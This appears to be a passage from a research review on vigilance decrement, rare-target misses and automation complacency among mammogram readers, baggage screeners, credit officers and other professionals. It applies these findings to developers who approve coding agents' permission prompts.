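Fatigue may not explain the shift in criterion either. People often begin a session expecting more signals than they will get, and they say "signal" less often as they learn the true rate. Klein and Feltmate report that an analysis of 30 studies strongly supported this idea. Part of the decline over time therefore comes from learning that signals are rare, and a rest probably would not undo that part.

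### Breaks, rewards and feedback

In Mackworth's clock experiments, a half-hour break, a telephone call in the middle of the watch, or feedback on performance reduced or eliminated the decline in detection. Urging participants to be especially attentive had no effect, which suggests that interfaces that rely on telling reviewers to be careful may not work either.

Shorter breaks can work too. In an early experiment that Klein and Feltmate describe, people watched for double jumps while also responding to flashes of light. Those who worked without interruption missed more jumps and responded to the flashes more slowly over time. With a 30-second pause every five minutes, both changes were much smaller.

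Some breaks may be too short to help. In *Periodic performance feedback and cognitive ability interactively mitigate the vigilance decrement*, Robison, Flores and Rudd (2026) paused the task for ten seconds after every 90 items, roughly every minute and a half. The performance of people who got only these pauses still declined quickly. Everyone in the experiment had the pauses, so it doesn't show whether performance would have declined even faster without them.

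Changing the task has had mixed results. In one experiment, detection fell under low and high mental load but held steady under moderate load, though a later experiment did not replicate this. Hemmerich and colleagues also cite studies in which more varied targets or extra steps improved performance. Designers could easily misapply that finding, since reviewers may just click through an extra approval step.

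Money helps under some conditions. In *Anticipation of Monetary Reward Can Attenuate the Vigilance Decrement*, Esterman, Grosso and colleagues (2016) showed people a stream of pictures that changed every 0.8 seconds. People had to press a key for cities, which made up nine in ten pictures, and refrain from pressing for mountains, which made up the rest. Everyone started with $18, and in one version each wrong press cost 25 cents. People given this kind of incentive performed better than an unpaid group from an earlier study, but their d' still fell by about 0.08 a minute over ten minutes.

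In the other version, only one mountain, outlined in green, affected the payment, and pressing for it would lose the full $18. People believed that it could appear at any time, but it always came after the ten minutes that the researchers analysed. Among the 18 people who did this version after the one with small losses, d' fell by 0.01 a minute, which is indistinguishable from no decline. But d' fell by about 0.1 a minute among the 17 others, who did this version first. Two follow-up experiments with 18 people each again found no reliable decline in those who already had practice, and one of them found none in beginners either.

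Esterman and colleagues suggest that small losses become less effective because people have less left to win or lose as the session goes on, while the threat of one large loss stays the same until the end. This pattern is hard to explain if people are running out of a resource, since a threat would not replenish it. However, the groups were small, and nobody knows whether the threat would still work after an hour. In studies of longer sessions, a surprise reward after one or two hours at least partly restored performance, but Hemmerich and colleagues warn that the benefit of a reward can be brief.

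A developer who approves commands is already in something like the second version, since one wrong approval could delete a database, but the developer doesn't believe it might happen today.

Robison and colleagues tested feedback on far more people. They flashed one character at a time for 40 milliseconds against a patterned background, and participants pressed a key for a zero but not for a D or a backward D. After each block of 90 characters, half the participants saw their accuracy for that block (hit rate minus false alarm rate), while the others saw only a countdown to the next block. Among 595 students who did the task for nine minutes, sensitivity (d') fell by 0.17 per block without feedback and by 0.03 with it. In a second experiment, 99 students did the task for 18 minutes, and d' fell by about 0.12 per block without feedback and 0.06 with it.

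A third experiment, with 281 students, found no effect. These students attended a much more selective university and scored higher on reasoning tests. When Robison and colleagues combined the data, feedback helped low scorers most and high scorers hardly at all, but the researchers had not planned that comparison, and the experiments also took place in different laboratories. Still, like the looming loss, the first two results count against depletion, because both groups had the same rest and one declined much less.

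Telling people their score requires knowing the right answers. In Robison and colleagues' experiment, the computer had a record of which characters were zeros. A coding agent's interface has no record of which commands were dangerous, and a developer who approves a harmful one may not find out for days. False feedback also worked in some older experiments, which suggests that part of the benefit comes from being made to think about one's own performance, but users would soon stop trusting a tool that invented their scores.

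### How approvals differ from laboratory watches

Approvals come slowly by the standards of this research. The practitioner who complained to Salerno and colleagues about clicking every ten seconds was facing six items a minute, while Parasuraman's slow condition had 15. At such rates, the taxonomy predicts that sensitivity will hold and the criterion will become stricter, although See and colleagues' figures make the prediction about sensitivity less certain. Even so, a developer who has approved commands all afternoon can probably still recognise a bad one if they look at it properly. Reviewers also set their own pace, at least in principle, and Hemmerich and colleagues cite evidence that this control helps.

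A prompt also stays on the screen until somebody answers it. In Gartenberg and colleagues' task, the letters were visible for only about half a second. Eye tracking showed that as the session went on, people took longer to look at the first letter, to move to the second and to respond, so they more often failed to look at both before the letters vanished. The same slowing would delay the answer to a prompt by a second or two and cause no error. Broadbent concluded in 1971, from the experiments then available, that detection does not decline when signals remain in view.

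That protection works only if the reviewer uses the time. A developer who wants to get back to work hurries even though the software sets no deadline, and an answer given during a lapse of attention is as final as any other.

Reviewers must respond to every prompt, whereas Mackworth's observers could sit still for minutes without anyone knowing whether they were watching. Having to respond did not prevent the decline in Parasuraman's study, where listeners rated every sound and still detected fewer targets as time went on. The picture task that Esterman and colleagues used is perhaps the closest laboratory match to approving commands, because people press the same key repeatedly and must stop themselves on the rare occasions when pressing is wrong. Skinner and Giesbrecht consider tasks like this a poor way to study vigilance, since they also test how well people can hold back a habitual movement.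 But holding back may be much of the difficulty for someone clicking "allow" for the fortieth time.

The size of the effect is another reason for caution. Mackworth's observers lost 10% of their detections in half an hour, and accuracy in Curley and colleagues' experiment fell by two percentage points. The rejection rate of Anthropic's testers fell by more than two-thirds in a single session, even though they worked on code between prompts. Time on task may have contributed, but such a large drop in people who regularly changed activity probably had one of the other causes as well. The laboratory results should apply more directly to someone whose whole job is to clear a continuous queue of requests from many agents.

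## Whether the decline appears in professional work

Regulators have based working rules on laboratory findings about vigilance. Airports in the European Union must give screeners a break or another task after 20 minutes at the X-ray screen, and British guidance for laboratories that examine cervical samples sets a break every 10 to 15 minutes. Few researchers have checked whether people decline in the same way in their real jobs. Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues (2024), in *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer*, counted 608 studies of the vigilance decrement in a medical database and only four of real work. They missed at least one, a 2016 study of airport screeners, but there is clearly little evidence. Two of the four studies concerned radar, with conflicting results. A wartime report found that operators detected less after 30 to 45 minutes, while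 a 1995 study of 16 operators, who watched live air traffic with simulated aircraft mixed in, found no decline.

### Reading mammograms in opposite orders

In England's breast screening programme, two specialists read each woman's mammograms. If they disagree about recalling her for more tests, a third reader or a panel decides. Readers work through batches of about 35 women, and a batch of 40 takes 20 to 30 minutes. Both readers normally follow the same order, so if their attention fades, the women at the end of the list get two inattentive readers. If one reader started from the other end, those women would get one fresh reader, who would sometimes spot a cancer that the other had missed. Reversing one reader's order should therefore lead to more disagreements, more recalls and more cancers found.

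Taylor-Phillips, Wallis and colleagues (2016), in *Effect of Using the Same vs Different Order for Second Readings*, tested this in the screening of 1,194,147 women at 46 centres. Just before a reader opened a batch, the software randomly assigned its two readers to the same order or opposite orders. In half of the same-order batches, both readers worked backwards, so none of the 360 readers could tell from the direction which group a batch was in. A cancer counted as found if the woman was recalled and further tests confirmed it.

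| | Opposite orders | Same order |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found | 0.88% | 0.87% |
| Women recalled | 4.14% | 4.17% |
| Readers disagreed | 3.43% | 3.48% |

All three differences are small enough to be due to chance. The trial was large enough to rule out the gain the researchers had hoped for, one extra cancer detected per 2,000 women. It had some practical flaws. Readers did not follow the planned order for about 13% of the women in the opposite-order group, and at 30 of the centres the second reader could see the first reader's decision. But reversing the order made no difference at the other 16 centres either.

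The result is weaker evidence against a decline than it looks, because the benefit of reversing one reader's order depends on whether the two readers miss the same cancers. Suppose each reader's hit rate falls steadily from 80% to 60% over a batch. If two equally alert readers always miss the same cancers, reversing one reader's order would raise the share found from 70% to 75%, or about one extra cancer per 2,000 women, which the trial would have detected. If their misses are unrelated, two readers going in the same order find 90.7% between them, and reversing one reader's order raises this only to 91.3%. That gain is one cancer per 15,000 women, far too small for the trial to detect.

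### What changes during a reading session

In the trial, individual readers were about as likely to find a cancer in the fortieth woman of a batch as in the first, but the share of women they wanted to recall fell from 6.4% to 4.6%. In *Fatigue and performance in interpreting breast screening mammograms* (2012), Taylor-Phillips, Clarke and colleagues had already reported that seven readers at one centre recalled more women in the first ten cases after a break than in the next ten.

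Readers often work through several batches in a row, so in the 2024 analysis Taylor-Phillips and colleagues counted how many women each reader had seen since their last break of at least 20 minutes. They followed performance up to the 200th woman, which takes most readers more than two hours. They also included cancers found within three years of a clear result, so this time they could count misses.

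| Women read since the last break | Recalled | Time spent on each |
|---|---|---|
| Start of session | 4.66% | 73.7 seconds |
| 100 | 3.69% | 60.6 seconds |
| 200 | 3.24% | 55.1 seconds |

As readers worked through a batch, they became faster and recalled fewer healthy women, with no significant change in the share of cancers they caught. Their ability to distinguish cancers from healthy cases (d') held steady, but they applied a stricter criterion for recall. Recalls also fell when readers went through the batches backwards, so the pattern was not caused by higher-risk women coming first.

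Breaks mostly affected the criterion, or how readily readers recalled women. Readers initially recalled about 5% of women after at least eight hours away, and about 4.7% after a pause of 20 minutes or more. A short break therefore made them more willing to recall women, without a visible gain in cancers found. English readers have little need for this change, because they already recall several healthy women for each cancer. A reviewer who almost never refuses anything might benefit more.

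Taylor-Phillips and colleagues conclude that accuracy improves over a session and that readers should be free to read up to 200 cases in a row, but their figures are also consistent with a modest fall in cancer detection. They estimate that the odds of finding a cancer fell by 0.2% for every five women read, with a plausible range from a 0.6% fall to a 0.08% rise. Compounded over 200 women, that estimate becomes a fall of about 8%, with a range from a fall of about 20% to a rise of 3%.

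A Norwegian study found a small decline among 148 radiologists who read the mammograms of 610,104 women. Over the first 100 cases of a session, the rate at which they found cancers fell by 5% and the rate at which they recalled healthy women fell by 19%. The English estimate is a 4% fall over the same number of cases, so the two sets of results are closer than their conclusions suggest. The Norwegian data also have weaknesses, because they leave out the cancers that radiologists missed and because the radiologists may have put difficult cases aside for later.

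A stricter criterion alone could produce a loss of this size. If a reader catches 80% of cancers at the start of a session, and the criterion then shifts enough to lower recalls from 4.66% to 3.24% while d' stays the same, the hit rate should fall to about 75%. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues suggest that the loss may be smaller in England, because readers there recall women so readily at the start that the first ones they stop recalling have only minimal signs and rarely have cancer. On either account, readers can still recognise a cancer as well as before but want more evidence before recalling a woman.

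### Baggage screening

Airport screeners decide on several bags a minute and rarely see a real bomb or gun. Many airports insert images of fictional threats into the X-ray images of real bags, which gives researchers images with known answers. Researchers usually can't tell from these systems which of the ordinary bags were harmless, so studies of live screening measure hits but not false alarms.

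*When and Why Threats Go Undetected* (Meuter and Lacherez, 2016) used data of this kind from sessions of up to 30 minutes. The hit rate held steady when bags came slowly. When they came faster than 5.4 images a minute, it fell from 94% to 92% after 20 minutes and to 87% after 30, according to *Time on task and task load in visual inspection* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2023). Buser's doctoral thesis, *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints* (2023), reports a fall of only two percentage points, which matches the 20-minute figure. Meuter and Lacherez did not control how fast the bags came, so busy periods may also have differed in other ways, such as what passengers were carrying.

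Buser and colleagues ran a four-month experiment at an international airport and randomly assigned screeners to sessions of up to an hour or the usual 20 minutes. They analyzed data from the 41 screeners who completed at least eight sessions. Both groups caught about 86% of the fictional threats. In the longer sessions, the hit rate fell over time only when bags came quickly, as they did for 15% of the images. Screeners also decided faster as a session went on and sent fewer bags for a manual search.

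People in the long-session group could stop whenever they felt tired, and their sessions averaged 35 minutes. The figures for the last 20 minutes of the hour therefore come largely from people who felt able to continue. When asked afterwards, they typically said screening became difficult after 30 to 40 minutes.

A much larger set of records does show a slight decline. Latscha, Schwaninger and colleagues (2024), in *Performance of X-ray baggage screeners in different work environments*, analysed 642,035 fictional threats shown to 1,482 screeners over two years. The hit rate, about 87%, fell within sessions of up to 25 minutes, and it fell faster when the load was high. At an average load, the loss works out at roughly one percentage point over 20 minutes. When the same screeners worked in a quiet room away from the checkpoint, their hit rate was 1.14 points higher, so the setting mattered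 about as much as the length of the session. The decline was no slower in the quiet room. Noise may not fully explain the higher hit rate, because the room also spared screeners from impatient passengers and may have been lit differently.

Researchers can count false alarms only if they know what is in every bag, which usually requires a simulation. Buser, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2020), in *Why stop after 20 minutes?*, gave 71 professional screeners an hour of X-ray images. One group took a ten-minute break after every 20 minutes, and the other took no breaks. Sensitivity did not fall in either group, and it rose slightly after the first 20 minutes. Breaks did not affect performance, but screeners without breaks reported more distress.

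The criterion did change, and the direction depended on how common the threats were. Each screener did the test twice, once with a threat in one image out of eight and once in every second image. After the first 20 minutes, screeners became less willing to reject a bag when threats were rarer and more willing when they were common. Fatigue can't easily explain opposite shifts in the same people. They were more likely learning how many threats to expect, especially since the criterion then stayed the same for the remaining 40 minutes.

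A decline in hits may take more than an hour to appear. In *Temporal Effects in a Security Inspection Task* (Ghylin, Drury and colleagues, 2007), certified screeners inspected X-ray images for four hours or 1,000 images. Hits and false alarms both fell between the first hour and the fourth. Sensitivity stayed the same, so the screeners had again become less willing to reject.

### Loans and parole

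Mammogram readers and baggage screeners let most cases through, but the bank credit officers studied in *Quantifying the cost of decision fatigue* (Baer and Schnall, 2021) turned most requests down. In March 2016, the 30 officers decided 26,501 requests from companies for easier loan repayment terms. They each handled an average of 46 requests a day, and together they approved 40%.

For a typical request, the chance of approval was 36% before 11 a.m. It was about four percentage points lower between noon and 2 p.m., returned roughly to the morning level between 3 and 5 p.m., and fell by almost four points again after that. Baer and Schnall adjusted for the size of the loan, the company's credit rating and the habits of each officer. But nobody assigned requests to times of day at random, so some other difference between morning and midday requests could have contributed. The bank recorded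 when officers made decisions but not when they took breaks, so the idea that lunch restored the officers depends on when they usually ate.

Baer and Schnall could check each decision against whether the company repaid what was due over the next year. Repayment is a less reliable guide to the right answer than a biopsy, because approving a request gives the company easier terms, which make it more likely to pay. They estimate that if officers had approved requests at the early-morning rate all day, they would have approved 569 more and the bank would have collected an extra $509,023 that month. This suggests that the extra refusals lost the bank money, but it does not establish that officers got worse at picking out the companies that would repay, since a stricter criterion would also produce more refusals.

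The best-known study of this kind, by Danziger and colleagues (2011), found that Israeli judges granted parole less often the longer they had gone without a break. Baer and Schnall describe two criticisms. First, the order of cases may not have been random. If judges arranged them by difficulty, prisoners heard late in a session may have had weaker cases. Second, granting parole may take longer than refusing it. A judge with ten minutes left before lunch might then hear one more quick case and leave a long one until afterwards, so the last decisions before a break would be mostly refusals, however alert the judge was. Baer and Schnall argue that neither problem affects their own results.

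There is also no objective way to tell whether a judge was right to refuse parole, so even hearing cases in random order would show only a change in how often judges refuse. Unlike the parole researchers, the mammography researchers had a recorded order that they could reverse and a medical test that showed who had cancer.

Baer and Schnall attribute the midday refusals to decision fatigue, a tendency to fall back on the easiest option after many hard choices. For a credit officer, that option is to refuse. In other work it can be to say yes, and Baer and Schnall cite research linking decision fatigue to doctors prescribing antibiotics that patients don't need. For a developer who wants an agent to get on with its work, the easiest option is to approve. If decision fatigue is real, developers should approve more as they tire.

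### Why the results differ

Pace explains part of the difference between professional work and the laboratory. Mackworth's observers had only a moment to notice each double jump, whereas a mammogram stays on the screen until the reader decides. In live baggage screening, where Buser and colleagues' participants had at most 20 seconds per image, hits fell mainly when the load was high. Speed seems to have mattered in Norway too, where the researchers attributed 17% of the fall in cancers found to faster reading. Radiologists there spent less time on each case than mammogram readers in England did.

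Expertise probably helps as well. Readers in England must read at least 5,000 cases a year, and experts can sometimes sense within a quarter of a second that an image is abnormal. A reader who starts with that impression may lose little by searching for less time. But training doesn't prevent a decline in every setting, since Ghylin and colleagues found that trained screeners caught fewer threats by the fourth hour.

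High stakes do not prevent the decline. The screeners whom Latscha and colleagues studied were protecting real flights, and their hit rate still fell slightly. Evidence from real work matters here because participants in an experiment know that nobody will die if they miss something, and radiologists perform differently in experiments and in the clinic.

Readers' freedom to stop may matter more than it appears to. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues checked whether the trend arose only because quick readers who recalled few women worked longer sessions. This is unlikely, because they found the same pattern in sessions of every length. But most of these sessions ended when the reader chose to stop, so the data can't show how someone who wanted a break would have done with another hundred cases. The study therefore doesn't support employers imposing two-hour sessions.

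A developer who approves commands also sets the pace and can take a break, but gets far less feedback than mammogram readers, who have regular audits, or baggage screeners, who learn at once when they miss a fictional threat.

The decline among Anthropic's testers was also much steeper than the fall in recalls over 200 mammograms. If a stricter criterion caused all of the testers' decline, the criterion moved by about 0.7 standard deviations. The fall in recalls corresponds to a shift of less than 0.2 standard deviations.

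## Expecting safety: rare bad items and a good record

A developer who has approved two hundred safe commands expects the next one to be safe, and is nearly always right. This expectation can cause even a rested developer to catch a smaller share of dangerous commands. It arises partly because dangerous commands are rare and partly because the agent has a good record. Researchers have mostly studied these two causes separately.

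### How rarity causes misses

Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, showed people cluttered images and asked whether each one contained a tool. People missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did. This tendency to miss a larger share of targets when they are rare is called the prevalence effect.

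Wolfe and colleagues attributed misses of rare items to how people decide when to stop looking. After many images without a tool, people give up on each one a little sooner, until they often stop too early to find a tool that is there. They also become more reluctant to report seeing one. Cox (2026), in *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*, notes that low prevalence typically reduces hits and false alarms together, as a stricter criterion for reporting a target would. The criterion becomes looser when targets are very common, according to *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* (2016).

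Stopping early and demanding more evidence would affect the review of permission prompts differently. A one-line command leaves little to search, so a reviewer who misses the danger in it has probably either seen the relevant words and judged them harmless or not really read them. In a hundred-line script, a reviewer used to finding nothing may stop after the first ten lines.

*Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (2025) lists experiments that found the same effect with letters, driving hazards, moving objects, X-rayed baggage, mammograms and skin lesions. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) studied 60 people who searched for targets at a prevalence of 10% or 50%. They attribute most misses of rare targets to mind wandering. If they are right, rarity and time on task both cause misses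 partly through mind wandering, which would make their effects harder to separate when a developer spends an afternoon approving requests.

People also seem to track how often each kind of target appears. In *The ultra-rare-item effect*, Mitroff and Biggs analysed millions of searches from a phone game in which players look for 78 different banned items in X-rayed bags. Players found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of the 30 that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. Unfamiliarity may explain some of that gap, since players who have seldom seen an item may not know what it looks like. Either way, the result is a concern for people who approve commands, because even if 5 requests in 1,000 are high-risk, they could be five different dangers that the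 reviewer has never seen before.

### Were the misses only hasty key presses?

Two years after the original experiment, Fleck and Mitroff proposed a more reassuring explanation in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* (2007). Someone who has pressed the "no target" key hundreds of times may notice the target but press the key anyway, because their finger is already moving. To test this, they had 20 people search for tools among toys, birds, clothes and other objects, and let half of them reverse their last answer by pressing a key during the next image.

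| Prevalence | Missed, no correction allowed | Missed, after corrections |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 4% |
| 10% | 19% | 10% |
| 2% | 31% | 10% |

Before corrections were counted, the second group had missed 27% of the rarest targets, about the same share as the first group. They used the correction key almost entirely for misses. People without the key slowed down just after missing a rare target, although nobody had told them about the mistake, so they seem to have realised it too late.

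Fleck and Mitroff's experiment was too small to establish their conclusion that rarity has no effect on errors when people can correct themselves. Each group had ten people, who each saw 20 of the rarest targets. Misses rose from 4% to 10%, which could be a real increase even though it was within the range of chance.

In later experiments with realistic X-ray images of luggage, the prevalence effect persisted even when people could correct their last answer or had to confirm each one. The images probably explain the difference from the earlier results. People recognise a hammer among toys and birds as soon as they look at it, but they can look at a knife that overlaps other objects in a suitcase and still not recognise it. Fleck and Mitroff themselves doubted that hasty responses explain missed tumours, because radiologists spend 30 to 90 seconds on a scan.

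Both kinds of miss probably occur with permission prompts. A developer may click "allow" and notice the word "delete" a moment later. Being able to undo the click would help in that case if the command had not yet run, but it would not help a developer who read the whole command and thought it was fine.

### Trained screeners and radiologists

Training does not remove the effect. In *Prevalence effects in newly trained airport checkpoint screeners* (2013), Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues tested new American screeners on five blocks of simulated bags. The screeners found a larger share of the threats when threats were common. But threats were common only in the fourth block, after the screeners had practised on three others, and that was also the only block in which they learned whether each answer was right. Prevalence may therefore not account for the whole improvement.

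Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe slipped 100 mammograms, half of them showing cancer, into a hospital's ordinary screening over many months, where cancer was rare. They also had radiologists read the same 100 cases as a single set in a laboratory. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* reports that the radiologists missed about 30% of the cancers in ordinary screening, more than twice the share they missed in the laboratory, while their false alarm rate was somewhat lower. The review suggests that rarity may cause perhaps half of all the cancers missed in screening. That estimate is generous, because reading test cases in a laboratory differs from clinical work in more than how often radiologists expect to see cancer.

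Trying harder doesn't seem to be enough. Scientific American's *Why We Don't See Lions, Bombs and Breast Cancers* argues that people have little voluntary control over the effect and can't overcome it by telling themselves that the target matters. Fleck and Mitroff warned their participants to resist an automatic "absent" response, but those without a correction key still missed 31% of the rarest targets.

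Changes to the task have also mostly failed to improve detection of rare targets. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven attempted remedies, including forcing people to respond more slowly and having two people search together. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback raised detection of the rare ones, but they also increased false alarms. *Spatial and temporal separation fails to counteract the effects of low prevalence* (Kunar, Rich and Wolfe, 2010) reports that dividing each search into two smaller parts did not help either.

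Rewards help somewhat more. In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* (2023), people found rare targets faster and more accurately when targets had unequal rewards than when all had the same reward. But when reward and frequency favored different targets, frequency had the stronger influence.

### How much evidence a reviewer should demand

When bad commands are rare, reviewers can reasonably require more evidence before flagging one. If nearly every command is safe, a slightly odd one is probably safe too. Signal detection theory provides a formula for how far this criterion should move.

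Suppose the reviewer has read an item and puts the chance that it is high-risk at q. On average, approving it costs q times the cost of a miss. Rejecting it costs (1 − q) times the cost of a false alarm. Rejecting is therefore cheaper when

q / (1 − q) > cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss

The left side is the odds of danger after reading the item. By Bayes' rule, it equals the odds before reading, p / (1 − p), where p is the prevalence, multiplied by the likelihood ratio. The likelihood ratio is how many times more often a high-risk item gives this impression than a routine one does. Substituting this and moving the prevalence to the other side gives the best criterion. Reject when

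likelihood ratio > [(1 − p) / p] × [cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss]

With 5 high-risk items in 1,000, there are 199 safe items for each high-risk one, so the first bracket is 199. If both errors are equally bad, the reviewer should reject a command only when its combination of features is at least 199 times as common among dangerous commands as among safe ones.

When the two bell curves are equally wide, the best c is the natural logarithm of this threshold, divided by d'. The developer in the first section had a d' of about 2.9, so c should be 5.29 / 2.9, or about 1.8. Since z(H) is d'/2 − c, the best hit rate is only about 35% if a miss and a false alarm are equally bad. A reviewer who followed the formula would therefore let through about two-thirds of the dangerous commands.

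But the costs are seldom equal. The table keeps the prevalence at 0.5% and d' at 2.9 and changes only the cost of a miss.

| Cost of a miss, in false alarms | Best c | Hit rate | Routine items rejected, of 995 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.8 | 35% | Fewer than 1 |
| 10 | 1.0 | 66% | 7 |
| 100 | 0.2 | 89% | 46 |
| 1,000 | −0.6 | 98% | 185 |

If a false alarm wastes a minute, a miss that wastes 1,000 times as much time wastes about 17 hours, which is reasonable for a deleted database. At that ratio, the best reviewer would catch 98% of the dangerous commands and stop 19% of the safe ones. Rarity alone therefore doesn't justify leniency. Even if only one command in 10,000 were dangerous, the best reviewer would still catch about 74% of the dangerous ones at the same ratio.

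We can also use the formula in reverse, to calculate how bad a miss would have to be, relative to a false alarm, for a reviewer's behaviour to make sense. At the start, the developer caught 80% of the dangerous commands and stopped 2% of the safe ones, which would be right if a miss were about 34 times as bad as a false alarm. After several hundred prompts, the developer caught 50% and stopped 0.2%, which would be right if a miss were about three times as bad. If a false alarm takes a minute, the developer is by then acting as if losing a database were only as bad as losing about three minutes.

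If missing a dangerous prompt is 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm, the reviewer should also refuse any prompt they haven't read, rather than click "allow" by reflex. Approving 1,000 unread prompts would let through 5 dangerous ones, which is as bad as 5,000 false alarms, whereas refusing them all would cause 995 false alarms.

In practice, nobody knows how common bad commands are or what their own d' is, and a mistake matters much more for some commands than for others. A developer asked to stop nearly one safe command in five would probably switch the prompts off. The advice also becomes useless when sensitivity is poor. At a d' of 0.9, a reviewer following the formula would stop about nine in ten safe commands. Anthropic's early testers would have had that d' if they rejected 3% of routine prompts. Such a reviewer needs better information about the commands more than a lower threshold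 for stopping them.

The formula is still useful because somebody has to state how harmful each kind of error is in order to use it. CREATE (2022), a research centre at the University of Southern California, proposes signal detection theory for aviation security partly for this reason, since a screening system can't avoid trading misses against false alarms. With coding agents, the trade-off may be chosen by the developer, who feels every delay, while an employer or its customers may bear much of the loss from a miss.

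### When rare items make people stricter

One set of experiments found that people call items "bad" more readily when bad items are rare. In *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment* (2018), David Levari and colleagues showed people 1,000 dots, one at a time, ranging from very purple to very blue, and asked whether each was blue. As the researchers made blue dots rarer, people began to call dots blue that they had earlier called purple. This happened even when people were warned about the change or paid to be consistent.

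Levari and colleagues also had people act as an ethics board reviewing research proposals. As clearly unethical proposals became rarer, people rejected more of the ambiguous ones. If the same happened with permission prompts, a developer who rarely saw a destructive command would become stricter about mildly odd ones, which is the opposite of what Anthropic's testers did.

Feedback explains part of the disagreement. Lyu, Levari and colleagues compared judgments with and without it in *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions* (2021). When people learned whether each answer was right, rarity made them more reluctant to report a target, as in the visual search experiments. Without feedback, they widened their definition of a target. Feedback can teach people how rare the targets really are, whereas people without it may judge each item against the ones they have seen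 recently, so that a bluish-purple dot looks blue after a long series of purple ones.

Feedback can't be the whole explanation, because Fleck and Mitroff gave none and their participants still missed more of the rare tools. The kind of judgment probably matters too. In a tool search, the hard part is mostly finding the hammer, and people don't start counting other things as hammers when hammers become scarce. A dot is in plain view, so people only have to decide how to classify it.

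Reviewers who approve commands can face either difficulty. They may need to notice that a script sends data to an outside server, which is a fact they could overlook, or to judge whether deleting old branches goes too far, which is a matter of degree.

Developers get little explicit feedback on their decisions, but the consequences they notice encourage approval. Refusing a safe command stops the work at once, while the harm from approving a dangerous one may take days to appear. This difference could make developers more lenient, although the lack of explicit feedback might otherwise be expected to widen the range of commands they consider dangerous. No experiment on permission prompts has tested this, but it would be easy to tell some reviewers after each prompt whether they had been right and tell others nothing.

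### A reliable system and a competing task

People also form a view of the system that produces the items, not just of how often bad ones appear. Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh gave the classic demonstration of automation complacency in *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced 'Complacency'* (1993), using a simplified flight simulator.

Participants had to keep a marker on target with a joystick and manage the fuel in a set of tanks. Meanwhile, an automated system monitored the engine gauges and corrected faults, and participants had to step in whenever it missed one. For some participants, the system always caught the same share of faults, either 87.5% or 56.25%. For the others, it alternated between these two rates every ten minutes.

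Participants using automation whose performance stayed consistent noticed about a third of the faults it missed, while those using automation whose performance varied noticed about four-fifths. Averaged over the groups, both kinds of automation missed the same number of faults, so the rarity of faults can't explain the gap. People seem to have stopped looking because the automation's record was steady.

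Participants stopped checking the gauges because they had other tasks to do. In a second experiment, participants had no joystick or fuel tanks to manage and only watched the gauges. They caught nearly all of the faults that the automation missed, even when the automation was consistent. Trust by itself did little harm when people had only one task, but when they had several, it affected which one they neglected.

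This is consistent with the difference between Anthropic's testers, who were also writing code, and Yan's participants, who only supervised. Mitchell and colleagues argue that people do not easily switch mid-task from fast, habitual thinking to the slow thinking a careful check requires. People can't overlook a permission prompt entirely, as they can an engine gauge, but a developer still thinking about the code can answer the prompt without taking it in.

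Mitchell and colleagues recall Lisanne Bainbridge's "irony of automation" from 1983: the more a system can do, the less its operators practise the work, so they are least prepared when it fails and they have to intervene. Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires that people who oversee high-risk AI systems be enabled to stay aware of their tendency to rely on them too much. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing the high-risk rules, originally due to apply from August 2026, until as late as December 2027 for many systems.

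### When checking less is reasonable

In *Attention and Complacency* (2000), Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki objected that the word "complacency" implies blame. Someone with several things to watch can't look at all of them at once, and it makes sense to look least often at whatever fails least often. Even a person who did this perfectly would sometimes be looking elsewhere when a fault occurred. To prove complacency, a researcher therefore has to show that the person looked less often than they should have, as well as that they missed a fault.

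The same reasoning applies to prompts. Suppose that reading one carefully takes ten seconds, that 5 in 1,000 are dangerous, and that a careful reader catches 80% of those. Reading then prevents one miss in every 250 prompts, which takes 2,500 seconds. Ignoring the small amount of time lost to false alarms, reading is worthwhile if a miss would take more than about 42 minutes to repair. If the agent improves and only 5 in 10,000 of its requests are dangerous, that threshold rises to about seven hours. A developer working on a disposable copy of a project, where the worst accident takes five minutes to repair, can reasonably approve without reading, but doing so on a production database is indefensible, however good the agent's record.

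A good record is also weaker evidence of safety than it seems. At a rate of 5 dangerous commands per 1,000, more than a third of developers would encounter none in their first 200 prompts. A developer who misses a dangerous command will count it as a success until they discover the damage, so checking less carefully makes the record look better.

In their October 2026 oversight study, Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed 12 regular users of generative AI before running a programming experiment. The users said they checked less when little was at stake, when they were in a hurry, when the task bored them or when the AI had been doing well. One had examined the system's work at first but stopped after a while: "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless." Others offloaded work deliberately. One called it a problem of discipline rather than awareness.

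Some interviewees didn't notice that they had stopped checking until something went wrong. One recalled that an AI had cited an article that didn't exist, which "snapped me out of it". Users who don't know they have stopped checking can't be weighing the effort of checking against its benefits, so the argument that complacency is a rational choice applies to only some of these cases.

The programmers in the experiment usually checked the code, but often in the wrong place. Of the 71 tasks with a hidden defect, they accepted only six on the supplied tests alone. In 23 others, the extra checking was generic, such as rerunning the given example or asking the agent to review its own code. In 35, the programmer produced evidence that exposed the defect, but in five of these did not recognize what it meant.

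In one task, the agent's code had to add up a member's charges, but it ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example might not reveal this error. Testing a charge followed by an equal refund would, because the balance should be zero. But someone has to think of that test, and they have little reason to once a check has passed.

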